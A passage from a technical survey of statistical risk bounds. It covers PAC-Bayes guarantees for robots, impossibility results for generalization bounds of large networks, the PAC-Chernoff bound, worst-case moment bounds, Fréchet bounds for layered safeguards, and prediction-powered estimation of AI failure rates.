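A simulated ground vehicle with a depth sensor, trained in 1,000 environments, was guaranteed to cross at least 87.9% of new environments without a collision, on average. For a robot arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed rate of successful grasps was 70.6%. A small drone had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, based on 1,000 simulated environments, and succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. The flights are consistent with the guarantee but add little evidence, because with two failures in 20 flights, we can only conclude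 at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 28%. The guarantee is for simulated environments and extends to real ones only if the simulator is accurate.

The approach is most useful when environments are scarce, because it uses the same ones for training and for the guarantee. A developer who can simulate as many environments as they like would get a tighter bound from a fresh test set. Majumdar's group later applied PAC-Bayes bounds to robots that learn by imitation. In 2023, the group used conformal prediction, the basis of conformal risk control, to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a person for help.

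### From a random model to a single one

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average risk of models drawn from the posterior $\rho$. If a system draws a new model from $\rho$ for every request, its failure rate is this average. Most developers deploy a single model, whose failure rate can differ from the average. An average of 6.3% could mean that 6.3% of the models always fail and the rest never fail.

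If the developer draws one model from $\rho$ and keeps it, a variant of the proof applies. The average of $e^{h(\theta)}\pi(\theta)/\rho(\theta)$ over draws from $\rho$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$. Applying Markov's inequality to the data and the draw together gives

$$L(\theta) \;\le\; \hat L(\theta)+\frac{1}{\lambda n}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}+\ln\frac{f(\lambda)}{\delta}\right]$$

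with probability at least $1-\delta$. The logarithm of the probability ratio at the drawn model replaces its average, the KL divergence. This version requires the developer to fix the rule that turns data into $\rho$ in advance. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a thesis by Rodríguez-Gálvez, contains a Chernoff version for a single draw.

Usually, though, the deployed model is the center of the posterior, the trained weights without added noise. Its risk can be much higher than the average risk over the posterior. In an extreme case, the posterior puts half its probability on each of two good models, and the model halfway between them always fails. Putting all the probability on the trained weights gives no useful bound, because the KL divergence from a continuous prior would be infinite.

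One remedy is to assume that the risk changes smoothly with the weights. Let $\rho$ be normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ weights, and suppose that the curvature of the risk is at most $\beta$ in every direction. A second-order expansion around $\mu$ gives

$$L(\mu) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho L+\frac{\beta d s^2}{2}.$$

Less noise reduces this penalty but raises the KL divergence, which is $\|\mu-\mu_0\|^2/(2s^2)$ for a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and the same variance. The developer also needs an upper limit on $\beta$, which is a property of the true risk. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) develops bounds of this kind for the classifier at the mean, including for losses without a common maximum.

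Alternatively, the developer can deploy all the models together. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the average prediction has a risk no higher than the models' average risk. For yes-or-no errors, a majority vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of the models, weighted by $\rho$, are wrong. By Markov's inequality, the vote's failure rate is at most twice the models' average failure rate, or 12.6% in the example.

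## What is gained when a bound for a trained network may depend on the distribution?

If a network can memorize its training examples, no bound computed from those examples alone is close to the true risk for every training method and every distribution. A bound that depends on the distribution can be that close. But the bound that Masegosa and Ortega propose for such networks is close because its margin is almost exactly the risk that the developer wants to limit. Their bound may help explain why some networks do well on new data, but it cannot certify that a particular network will.

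### Two learners with identical output

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no models is the largest number $d$ of inputs for which the class contains a model for each of the $2^d$ possible labelings. For large neural networks, $d$ grows at least in proportion to the number of connections, so it often exceeds the number of training examples.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that with at most $d/2$ training examples, no single method can estimate the risk to better than about 1/8 for every algorithm and distribution. The method may use the training set, the trained model and the model class, but not the algorithm or the distribution. The result holds even if the labels contain no noise.

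Suppose the class can label 100,000 equally likely inputs in every possible way, and a coin flip decides each input's true label. The training set is 50,000 random draws from these inputs. Because some inputs are drawn more than once, about 61% of the 100,000 never appear.

A lucky learner returns one fixed model whenever that model fits the training data. That model happens to be the true labeling, so the learner's risk is zero. A guessing learner picks at random among all models that fit the data. Its model is right on the training inputs and wrong on about half of the others, so its risk is about 30%.

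Given the training data, the true labels of the unseen inputs are coin flips, and so are the guessing learner's answers. The training set and the returned model therefore have the same joint distribution in both cases, and any estimate based on them does too. But no number is less than 15 percentage points away from both 0% and 30%. (The proof counts every draw as a new input, which gives a risk of 25% and an error of 1/8.)

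An upper bound has to be even further off. To be valid for the guessing learner, it must almost always be at least 30%, so it is also at least 30% for the lucky learner, whose model never fails.

The labels in this construction have no relation to the inputs, so learning is impossible. Real images are related to their labels, but a bound that holds for every distribution must also cover cases where there is no relation. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for such large models specify the distributions for which it is tight, or make explicit assumptions about the training algorithm.

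### Learning well and knowing it

An estimator that also knows the training algorithm can sometimes do better. For instance, if the algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same model, the training loss is a good estimate of the risk. For algorithms that do learn, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well the algorithm learns and how well one can estimate its risk.

Suppose training sets from two groups of tasks are often indistinguishable, and there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn all the tasks. An algorithm that does well on one group must then do badly on the other. When a training set could have come from either group, the algorithm returns the same model in both cases, and the estimator returns the same risk estimate. The model's risk is low in one case and high in the other, so in at least one case the estimate is off by at least half the difference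 between the two risks.

In one example, each input is a list of $d$ integers from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of those integers modulo 11. Functions with different weights disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a learned function has a risk of either 0% or 91%. Gastpar and colleagues consider algorithms that prefer functions from a fixed subset whenever one fits the data. With fewer than $d$ examples, no method can estimate such an algorithm's risk to within 45 percentage points with more than 60% probability on every task, whereas a coin flip between 0% and 91% is right with 50% probability.

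Some specially designed networks can learn part of the two-label version of this problem by gradient descent, so the trade-off applies to at least some neural networks. The paper does not show that the trade-off applies to ordinary image classifiers, and it acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the theorems mean in practice.

### Failures of uniform convergence

Uniform convergence means that training loss and risk are close for every model in a class at once. The union bound is the simplest way to prove it. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed a case where an algorithm does well on new data, but uniform convergence fails for every class likely to contain its output.

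*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) points out that this failure concerns accurate models that do badly on an unlucky sample. A certificate only has to rule out inaccurate models that do well on the training data, so one-sided bounds might still work.

Their own result does limit one-sided bounds. It concerns linear regression that chooses, among all exact fits to noisy training data, the one with the smallest weights. They consider bounds that use only the fitted function, the number of examples and the confidence level, and that do not get much worse with more data. For certain distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess of the risk over its best possible value shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but for most sample sizes any such bound on that excess stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

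The proof compares these distributions with others that have a limited number of possible inputs, so a test input is often already in the training set. On such an input, the fitted function reproduces the noise it memorized, so its risk is high. With Gaussian inputs, no input recurs and the memorized noise does little harm. Once repeated inputs are merged, the two kinds of training set have the same distribution and lead to the same fitted functions. A bound that is valid for the limited inputs must therefore be loose for the Gaussian ones. However, an evaluator who looked at the training set would notice the repeats, so the result does not cover bounds that use the training set.

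### What the impossibility results allow

These theorems apply only to estimators that have no fresh examples, so they do not limit what a held-out set can show. In the coin-flip construction, the guessing learner's model has less than a 3% chance of getting all ten fresh examples right, while the lucky learner's model always does. Ten fresh examples can therefore distinguish the two models, although 50,000 training examples cannot. Gastpar and colleagues set this option aside because a held-out set measures how well a model does without explaining why.

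The theorems also allow a bound to be tight for a particular network. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples, using images of handwritten digits. Gastpar and colleagues argue that such a result relies on implicit assumptions, for example that training ends in a flat region near its starting point.

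But the developer does not have to verify those assumptions, because the bound is valid whether or not they hold. They affect only whether the bound is low. If a PAC-Bayes bound gives a limit of 6.3%, as in the example in the last section, the developer can rely on it at the stated confidence level. The theorem only means that the same formula must give a loose limit for many other combinations of algorithm and distribution.

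### A bound for networks with 600 million parameters

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports much more general success, with bounds for 30 image classifiers of up to 645 million parameters, calculated using the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The method divides the input space into 200 regions and counts the training images in each. With randomly placed regions, the reported bound on the error rate of one of the largest networks is 42.2%, while its actual error rate is 5.6% on the training images and 11.8% on the test images.

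The theorem assumes that the images are i.i.d., that the loss is bounded, and that the regions do not depend on the trained network or the training images. The network may depend on the training images in any way.

These assumptions are not enough. A model that stores every training image with its label and answers "goldfish" to everything else makes no errors on the training data. But it is wrong about 99.9% of new images if there are 1,000 equally common categories and new images do not duplicate old ones. The theorem's margin does not depend on the model and, with the random regions, is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, so the theorem would limit this model's error rate to 36.65%.

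An actual network also contradicts the theorem. The network from the last section that learned shuffled labels has a training error of zero and a test error of 90%, but with 50,000 training images and 20 equally common regions, the theorem limits the test error to about 54%.

The proof goes wrong when it fixes the trained network and then treats the training images in each region as fresh draws. The training images helped determine the network, so its average loss on them can be far below its risk. All 30 ImageNet networks have measured test errors below their reported limits, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

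### The PAC-Chernoff bound

Masegosa and Ortega take the opposite approach and put the distribution into the formula. Their bound is for interpolators, which are models with almost no loss on their training data. A computer stores each of a network's $p$ parameters as one of $k$ values, so there are $k^p$ possible networks. If the examples are i.i.d. and the losses are non-negative with a finite mean, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $\theta$ satisfies

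$$L(\theta)\;\le\;\hat L(\theta)+I_\theta^{-1}(s),\qquad s=\frac1n\ln\frac{k^p}{\delta},$$

where $I_\theta$ is the rate function of the network's loss.

The proof uses the union bound from the last section, with the Chernoff bound in place of Hoeffding's inequality. Each network's risk exceeds its training loss by more than $I_\theta^{-1}(s)$ with probability at most $e^{-ns}=\delta/k^p$, and there are $k^p$ networks. The margin now differs between networks because it depends on how each network's loss varies over the true distribution.

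This is why the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues does not apply. The lucky learner's model never fails on new inputs, so its margin is zero. The guessing learner's model fails on 30% of them, and its margin is 30%. The formula distinguishes the two models because it includes the distribution of their losses on new inputs, which was not available to the estimator.

Masegosa and Ortega interpret the rate function as a measure of smoothness. They call one network smoother than another up to $\beta$ if its rate function is at least as high at every gap between 0 and $\beta$. For small enough gaps, the smoother network is the one whose loss has lower variance. Smoothness depends on the data distribution, so which of two networks is smoother can change from one distribution to another.

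To illustrate the idea, they trained the 1.8-million-parameter network from the last section, an Inception image classifier, in five ways on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 84.4% | 0.65 |
| Random cropping of images | 99.94% | 86.9% | 0.58 |
| Penalty on large weights | 100% | 86.6% | 0.49 |
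| Cropping and penalty | 99.98% | 88.5% | 0.42 |
| Random labels | 100% | 10.1% | 5.52 |

Training accuracy hardly differs between these networks, so it cannot explain the difference in test accuracy. But the network with both cropping and the weight penalty has a higher rate function than the standard one, and its average loss varied less between random sets of 50 test images.

The untrained network's loss varied least. It was close to $\ln 10$, or 2.30, on every set, because the network gave all ten categories nearly the same probability. Smoothness is therefore a good sign only when the training loss is also low. If two fixed networks both do very well on a sample, the result is less likely to be due to luck for the one whose loss varies less.

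### How informative is "perfectly tight"?

Masegosa and Ortega describe their bound as "perfectly tight" for interpolators. If the training loss is at most $\varepsilon$, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$I_\theta^{-1}(s)\;\le\;L(\theta)\;\le\;I_\theta^{-1}(s)+\varepsilon.$$

The right-hand inequality is the PAC-Chernoff bound. The left-hand one follows from the definition of the inverse rate function and would hold without any data. Let $m$ be the smallest possible loss. Since $L-\ell$ never exceeds $L-m$, the CGF $J(\lambda)$ is at most $\lambda(L-m)$. Hence

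$$I^{-1}(s)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{J(\lambda)+s}{\lambda}\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\left(L-m+\frac s\lambda\right)=L-m.$$

However large $s$ is, the margin cannot exceed the risk minus the minimum loss.

This kind of tightness is easy to achieve. For non-negative losses, the bound $L\le\hat L+L$ always holds, and its right-hand side is within $\varepsilon$ of the risk when $\hat L\le\varepsilon$. The PAC-Chernoff bound improves on this trivial bound only if its margin is noticeably smaller than $L$.

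For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, $\ln k^p$ is about 22.2 million nats. With 50,000 examples, $s$ is therefore about 444 nats.

To see what the PAC-Chernoff margin becomes, suppose that a fraction $r$ of new inputs have a loss of at most $t$. Then $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\ell}]\ge re^{-\lambda t}$, so $J(\lambda)\ge\lambda(L-t)+\ln r$ and

$$\frac{J(\lambda)+s}{\lambda}\;\ge\;L-t+\frac{s-\ln(1/r)}{\lambda}.$$

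If $s\ge\ln(1/r)$, the last term is not negative, so the margin is at least $L-t$. At $s=444$, the condition holds for any $r$ down to about $10^{-192}$. The margin is therefore practically equal to the risk as long as the network has near-zero loss on even a tiny share of inputs.

For yes-or-no failures, the margin equals the failure rate unless that rate is within $10^{-192}$ of 100%, so the bound reduces to $L\le\hat L+L$, which is always true. For a network that fails 5% of the time, the margin falls below 5% only when $s$ is less than $\ln(1/0.95)$, or 0.051 nats. That would require about 430 million training examples, or a network with no more than 115 parameters.

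Masegosa and Ortega's second experiment shows the same effect. They trained convolutional networks with between 4,000 and 1.16 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Among the networks in their table, the test loss rose from 1.17 at 32,000 parameters to 2.28 at 395,000, then fell to 1.72 at the largest size, a pattern called double descent. For the interpolators, the bound was close to the test loss, at 2.30 for 395,000 parameters and 1.74 for the largest size.

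But even the network with 32,000 parameters has an $s$ of 14 nats. For networks of that size or larger, the bound is essentially the test loss plus the training loss, so it follows the test loss automatically.

### What the rate function explains

The same problem affects the claim that smoother interpolators have a lower risk. Masegosa and Ortega prove that if an interpolator $\theta$ is smoother than another network $\theta'$ up to $\beta=I_\theta^{-1}(s)$, then with high probability $L(\theta)\le L(\theta')+\varepsilon$. A rate function is infinite at gaps larger than the risk, because non-negative losses cannot average less than zero. If $L(\theta')$ were below $\beta$, the rate function of $\theta'$ would be infinite at some gaps where that of $\theta$ is finite, so $\theta$ would not be smoother up to $\beta$. The smoothness condition therefore implies $L(\theta')\ge\beta$. At $s=444$,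 $\beta$ is practically $L(\theta)$, so the condition already implies most of the theorem's conclusion.

Their theorem on model size is not circular, but it explains little. Let $L^*$ be the lowest risk of any network in the class. With high probability, a network can have a training loss of $\varepsilon<L^*$ only if it has at least

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{n\,I_\theta(L^*-\varepsilon)+\ln\delta}{\ln k}$$

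parameters. Smoother interpolators therefore need more parameters. But suppose that half of all new images have a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. The rate function is then at most $\ln 2$ at this point, and the formula requires no more than about 1,560 parameters for 50,000 images. The Inception network has 1.8 million. Masegosa and Ortega acknowledge that their theory does not settle why larger interpolators become smoother. They suggest that larger networks are better at capturing which changes to an image leave its category the same.

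An experiment by Masegosa and Ortega supports the idea that dependence on the distribution matters. They rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. The Inception network's test accuracy fell from 74% to 42%, and its rate function fell too. The accuracy of a fully connected network, whose architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbors, hardly changed, at 52% and 51%. The number of parameters and the number of examples stayed the same, so a bound based only on those could not have predicted the drop in Inception's accuracy, while a quantity that depends on both the network and the distribution can at least reflect it.

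Data augmentation allows a non-circular comparison. Suppose the data contain randomly shifted or rotated versions of original images. For a fixed network, averaging the loss over all versions of each original leaves the risk unchanged and never lowers the rate function. Averaging removes the variation due to which version was sampled, so a misleading sample becomes less likely.

At $s=444$, though, the PAC-Chernoff margin is nearly the same with and without the averaging, because the risk is the same. The rate function can make a difference only if $s$ is much smaller. A PAC-Bayes version allows a much smaller $s$ by replacing $\ln k^p$ with the KL divergence between posterior and prior.

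A posterior could consist of networks like the one with the weight penalty, which has a test log-loss of 0.49, almost no training loss and a second moment of about 2.45. If its KL divergence were below about 2,400 nats, the theorem of Casado and colleagues from the last section would imply a risk below 0.49, so the KL divergence is at least about 2,400 nats with 95% confidence. If half of all new images have a loss near zero, the margin again practically equals the risk once the KL divergence exceeds about 35,000 nats. The shape of the rate function therefore matters only between these two values, which are both far below the 40 million nats of the union bound.

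### From explanation to certificate

To certify a network, a developer must replace its unknown rate function with something known. Suppose the developer knows the second moment of the loss is 2.45. For the Inception network, $s$ is 805 nats, so the second-moment margin $\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell^2]\,s}$ is about 63. The margin with the true rate function is at most 0.49, but only because that function includes the risk itself. The second moment contains much less information, and its bound is useless because a network that gives all ten categories equal probability has a log-loss of only 2.30.

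Other facts about the distribution have a similar problem. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki, 2025) derives a bound that is independent of model size. The bound uses the Rényi entropy of the data, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads over the possible examples. If a deterministic algorithm ignores the order of its training examples, its output depends only on how many times each distinct example appears. When the data come from a small number of distinct examples, there are few likely sets of counts, so a union bound over training sets can replace the one over models.

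This does not presuppose the risk, but the data must be very repetitive. With 50,000 training examples, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, the margin is below 1 only if there are fewer than about 2,300 distinct, equally likely examples. Each would then appear more than 20 times on average in the training set, whereas photographs almost never repeat. The theorem also does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks.

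The developer could instead estimate the rate function from fresh images, as Masegosa and Ortega do to illustrate their theory. But fresh images can also bound the error rate directly, without the rate function or the number of parameters. The network with cropping and the weight penalty misclassifies 11.55% of the 10,000 test images. If nobody used those images to choose the network, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate is about 12.1% at 95% confidence.

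## What can moments and marginals supply?

An evaluator who knows only a few facts about a distribution can calculate the highest failure probability those facts allow. When the facts are moments, such as the mean and variance, that probability is often high. If the evaluator knows nothing else, a loss at least five standard deviations above the mean could occur up to 3.8% of the time, compared with at most about four times in a million for a sub-Gaussian loss. Marginals describe each variable separately, so they don't show whether failures happen together. They are more useful in evaluation, where known shares of prompt types and large collections of unlabeled responses can correct or sharpen an estimate.

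### The worst case that the facts allow

Suppose an AI system's answers have an average harm score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. By Markov's inequality, at most 2.5% of the answers score 8 or more. No smaller limit follows from the average alone, because 2.5% of the answers might score exactly 8 and the rest 0.

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) treats all partial knowledge this way. It takes the set of all scenarios consistent with the known facts and calculates the lowest and highest failure probabilities in that set. The system is safe if the highest is acceptable and unsafe if even the lowest is too high. Otherwise, deciding requires more information. These conclusions assume that the true scenario is in the set.

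When the known facts are moments, meaning averages of powers of a variable, finding the worst case is called the moment problem. Pafnuty Chebyshev posed a version of it in 1874, and his student Andrey Markov solved it ten years later. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, present it as a pair of optimization problems. One searches over all distributions with the given moments for the one that makes failure most likely. The other, called the dual, searches over polynomials $g$ that are at least 1 wherever the system fails and at least 0 everywhere else. Every such polynomial gives a valid bound:

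$$P(X \text{ is a failure}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[g(X)] = y_0+y_1\mathbb{E}[X]+\dots+y_k\mathbb{E}[X^k].$$

The right-hand side contains only the polynomial's coefficients $y_i$ and the known moments. The lowest such bound equals the true worst case unless the moments lie on the boundary of the set of possible moments.

Suppose the loss has mean $L$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a failure is a loss of at least $L+d\sigma$. The best polynomial is

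$$g(x) = \left(\frac{(x-L)/\sigma+1/d}{d+1/d}\right)^2, \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbb{E}[g(X)] = \frac{1}{1+d^2}.$$

By Cantelli's inequality, a single loss with mean $L$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has probability at most $1/(1+d^2)$ of reaching $L+d\sigma$ or more, for any $d>0$. No smaller upper bound is possible from the mean and variance alone, because a distribution that puts probability $1/(1+d^2)$ on $L+d\sigma$ and the rest on $L-\sigma/d$ has the right mean and variance. At five standard deviations the bound is 1/26, or 3.8%. In the worst case, one outcome in 26 is a disaster and the other 25 are slightly better than average.

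For a sub-Gaussian loss with variance factor $\sigma^2$, the Chernoff bound gives $e^{-25/2}$, or 3.7 in a million. Bounds based on higher moments approach this figure slowly. If the evaluator also knows that the fourth central moment equals that of a normal variable, Markov's inequality applied to the fourth power gives 0.48%. The sixth moment gives 0.10%, and a bound of about five in a million requires the 24th moment, which few evaluators will know.

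For a single variable, standard software can solve the dual as a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. For several variables, Bertsimas and Popescu give an efficient algorithm when the means and covariances are known, the variables can take any real value, and the failure region consists of a few convex pieces. If the variables cannot be negative, or if third moments are also known, the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably does not exist.

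### What each assumption is worth

Owhadi and colleagues illustrate their method with a gun that fires a steel ball 1.8 mm across at a steel plate. The plate's thickness varies between 1.5 and 2.7 mm, the angle of impact between 0 and 30 degrees from the perpendicular, and the speed between 2.1 and 2.8 km/s. A shot fails if it does not pierce the plate. The three inputs are independent, and the average area of the hole is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm².

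| What is known | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| Independence, average hole, largest effect of each input (McDiarmid's inequality) | 66.4% |
| The same facts, with the exact worst case | 43.7% |
| Independence, average hole, formula for the hole's size | 37.9% |
| The formula case, plus a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula case, plus a median angle of 15 degrees | 36.5% |
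| The formula case, plus a fixed angle of 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| The formula and the full distribution (all inputs uniform) | 3.8% |

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions of independent inputs. It uses the largest change that each input can cause by itself, which is 8.86 mm² for thickness, 7.20 for speed and 4.17 for angle. With an average hole of at least 5.5 mm², the bound is $e^{-2(5.5)^2/(8.86^2+7.20^2+4.17^2)}$, or 66.4%. The exact worst case under the same assumptions is

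$$\frac{(8.86+7.20-5.5)^2}{4\times8.86\times7.20} = 43.7\%.$$

The angle does not appear in this formula, so learning that it matters less than assumed would not lower the limit at all.

The drop from 66.4% to 43.7% comes from better mathematics, and every later drop comes from better information. *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys* (2022) likewise notes that the optimal version of McDiarmid's inequality is already the best possible bound, so any improvement requires other facts. Owhadi and colleagues add that calling a bound "tight" can be confusing unless one also states the information it is tight for. The 28.0% limit is tight for the information it uses, even though the failure rate is only 3.8% when all inputs are uniform.

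The worst case also shows which further facts would lower the limit. In the worst case for the 37.9% limit, 37.9% of the plates are as thick as possible and the rest are as thin as possible. Every shot hits at a right angle and at 2.289 km/s, just too slow to pierce the thickest plate. Ruling out steep angles would therefore not lower the limit, but better control of thickness probably would. Owhadi and colleagues also calculate that finding 60% of shots to be faster than 2.45 km/s is enough to keep the failure rate within 30%, while keeping it within 10% requires more than 90% of shots to be that fast.

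The paper proves that this worst case needs at most two values per input, so a genetic algorithm can search over a few numbers instead of all distributions. If the algorithm misses the worst case, the reported bound is too low, and the paper gives no proof that it always finds it. The dual avoids this problem because even a poorly chosen polynomial gives a valid bound.

### A reserve for 100 agents

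In many safety problems, the harm is a sum of contributions whose sizes someone can choose. Suppose a company runs 100 trading agents, and each agent's daily loss can differ from its forecast by at most $1,000. The company wants a reserve that covers the total excess loss except with probability $\alpha = 10^{-6}$.

Let $\xi_j$ be agent $j$'s excess loss per dollar at stake, a number between −1 and 1, and let $z_j$ be its stake. If the $\xi_j$ are independent and $\Lambda_j(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\xi_j}]$, the Chernoff argument with $\lambda=1/t$ shows that a reserve $b$ is sufficient if

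$$\inf_{t>0}\Big[\sum_j t\,\Lambda_j(z_j/t)+t\ln\tfrac1\alpha\Big]\;\le\; b.$$

Nemirovski and Shapiro call this condition the Bernstein approximation in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006). The expression in brackets is jointly convex in the stakes and $t$, so a computer can efficiently find the most profitable stakes that satisfy the condition. The exact requirement, that the total exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\alpha$, is often intractable even when all the distributions are known.

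If the company does not know the distributions, it can replace each $\Lambda_j$ with the highest value that the known facts allow. Nemirovski and Shapiro list these upper bounds for various kinds of partial knowledge. The reserves below are for equal stakes of $1,000.

| What is known about each $\xi_j$, besides independence | Ceiling on $\Lambda_j(\lambda)$ for $\lambda>0$ | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
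| Range | $\lambda$ | $100,000 |
| Range, mean zero | $\ln\cosh\lambda$ | $51,300 |
| Range, mean zero, variance at most 0.01 | $\ln\frac{e^{-0.01\lambda}+0.01e^{\lambda}}{1.01}$ | $8,800 |
| Range, symmetric around zero, variance at most 0.01 | $\ln(0.99+0.01\cosh\lambda)$ | $7,400 |

If the company knows only the range of possible losses, independence doesn't help, since every agent might lose the maximum every day. Once the company also knows that the forecasts are right on average, independent errors partly cancel.

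The approximation is cautious even when the distributions are fully known. Nemirovski and Shapiro used it to choose a portfolio of cash and 64 simulated risky assets whose profit could fall short of a promised level in at most 5% of cases. The promised profit was 5.9%, and the portfolio fell short of it in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. When they set the risk in the approximation to 30% instead of 5% and checked the result by simulation, the promised profit rose to 6.9%, with a shortfall in 4.3% of cases. They estimated that the promised profit could not exceed 8.0% for any portfolio that met the 5% condition.

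Some of this conservatism comes from using the exponential function. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that replacing it with a piecewise linear function gives the tightest bound of this type. But the exponential makes the calculation easy because, unlike the piecewise linear function, it turns a sum over agents into a product with one factor per agent.

### Marginals without the joint distribution

The reserve of $8,800 depends on the agents' independence, which data on each agent separately cannot establish. Suppose each agent loses $1,000 on a given day with probability 1/101 and gains $10 otherwise. The excess loss per dollar then has mean zero and variance 0.01. If all the agents use the same model and make the same mistakes, they lose $100,000 together on about one day in 101. The company then needs a reserve of the full $100,000, even though each agent's own loss distribution is unchanged.

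The same gap appears with simple shares. If 10% of prompts are in Swahili and 5% are about medicine, then between 0% and 5% are medical prompts in Swahili. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller group, and it can be empty because the two groups together make up only 15% of prompts. The familiar product, 0.5%, requires the language and the topic to be independent. In general, for events with probabilities $p$ and $q$,

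$$\max(0,\,p+q-1)\;\le\; P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p,q).$$

According to *Frechet inequalities via convex optimization*, such rules appear implicitly in George Boole's work on logic, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935. They matter for layered safeguards because two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests may both miss the same 1%. A combined miss rate of one in 10,000 assumes independent misses, which is doubtful if the filters were trained on similar data.

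For sums, there is a corresponding bound on the CGF. Take any losses $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_k$, however dependent, and any positive weights $w_j$ that sum to one. Hölder's inequality gives

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\xi_1+\dots+\xi_k)}\big]\;\le\;\sum_j w_j\,\Lambda_j(\lambda/w_j).$$

To prove it, set $a_j=\lambda\xi_j/w_j-\Lambda_j(\lambda/w_j)$, so that $\mathbb{E}[e^{a_j}]=1$ by the definition of $\Lambda_j$. The exponential function is convex, so $e^{\sum_j w_ja_j}\le\sum_j w_je^{a_j}$. The right-hand side has expectation 1, and therefore

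$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_j\xi_j-\sum_j w_j\Lambda_j(\lambda/w_j)}\Big]\;\le\;1.$$

Moving the constant to the other side and taking logarithms gives the result. The proof doesn't require independence because it never multiplies expectations.

For $k$ normal losses with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, equal weights give the upper bound $\Lambda(k\lambda)=k^2\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$ on the CGF of the sum. The sum attains this bound when all the losses are identical, in which case it is normal with standard deviation $k\sigma$. If the losses are independent, the sum has CGF $k\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt k\,\sigma$. With 100 losses, the standard deviation of the sum is $100\sigma$ if they are identical and $10\sigma$ if they are independent. Under this bound, an average of 100 test results that may depend on each other in any way is therefore no more reliable than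 a single result.

Assuming that the losses are uncorrelated does not fix this. Their sum then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt k\,\sigma$, but Bertsimas and Popescu show that it can still exceed its mean by $d$ standard deviations with probability $1/(1+d^2)$, however large $k$ is. At five standard deviations that is again 3.8%. The central limit theorem would predict about three in ten million for a large sum of independent losses, but it can fail when the losses are only uncorrelated.

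### Reweighting by known shares

Marginals can be used to correct an evaluation whose mix of prompts differs from the mix in use. Suppose a system fails on 1% of 1,000 coding prompts and 10% of 1,000 medical prompts, for an overall failure rate of 5.5%. If 95% of the requests in usage logs are about coding and 5% are about medicine, the better estimate of the failure rate in use is $0.95\times1\%+0.05\times10\%$, or 1.45%.

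For independent tests, the CGFs of the weighted results add up. If group $g$ has a known share $w_g$ and $n_g$ tests, Hoeffding's ceiling gives the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_g\frac{w_g^2}{n_g}}.$$

In the example this is 3.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, the same as about 1,100 tests with the real mix of prompts would give. The evaluator effectively wasted the other 900 tests by running too many medical prompts. A group with no tests adds its whole share to the upper limit, since every request in it might fail.

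The calculation assumes that the tested prompts within each group resemble the real ones. If they don't, the evaluator needs a correction for shifted inputs.

Knowing the shares of prompts by topic and by language separately again leaves their overlap unknown. Suppose the system fails on 20% of medical prompts in Swahili and on 1% of everything else. With the shares from before, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 1.95%, and would be 1.1% if topic and language were independent. Counting the medical prompts in Swahili would determine the rate, and doesn't require judging whether any answer was harmful.

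### Many unlabeled responses and a few labels

Often an evaluator has a large number of real responses but can afford human labels for only a few. A language model can judge the rest, but the judge makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. Let $\ell_i$ be the human label of response $x_i$ for $n$ labeled responses, and let $f$ be the judge's verdict, which is also available for $N$ unlabeled responses $x'_j$. The estimate of the risk is

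$$\hat L_w=\frac wN\sum_{j=1}^N f(x'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_i-w f(x_i)\big).$$

The unlabeled responses determine the judge's average verdict precisely, and the labeled ones estimate how far that average is from the truth. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the combined estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight $w$, even if the judge is biased, because the judge's contributions cancel on average. With a suitable $w$, its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone.

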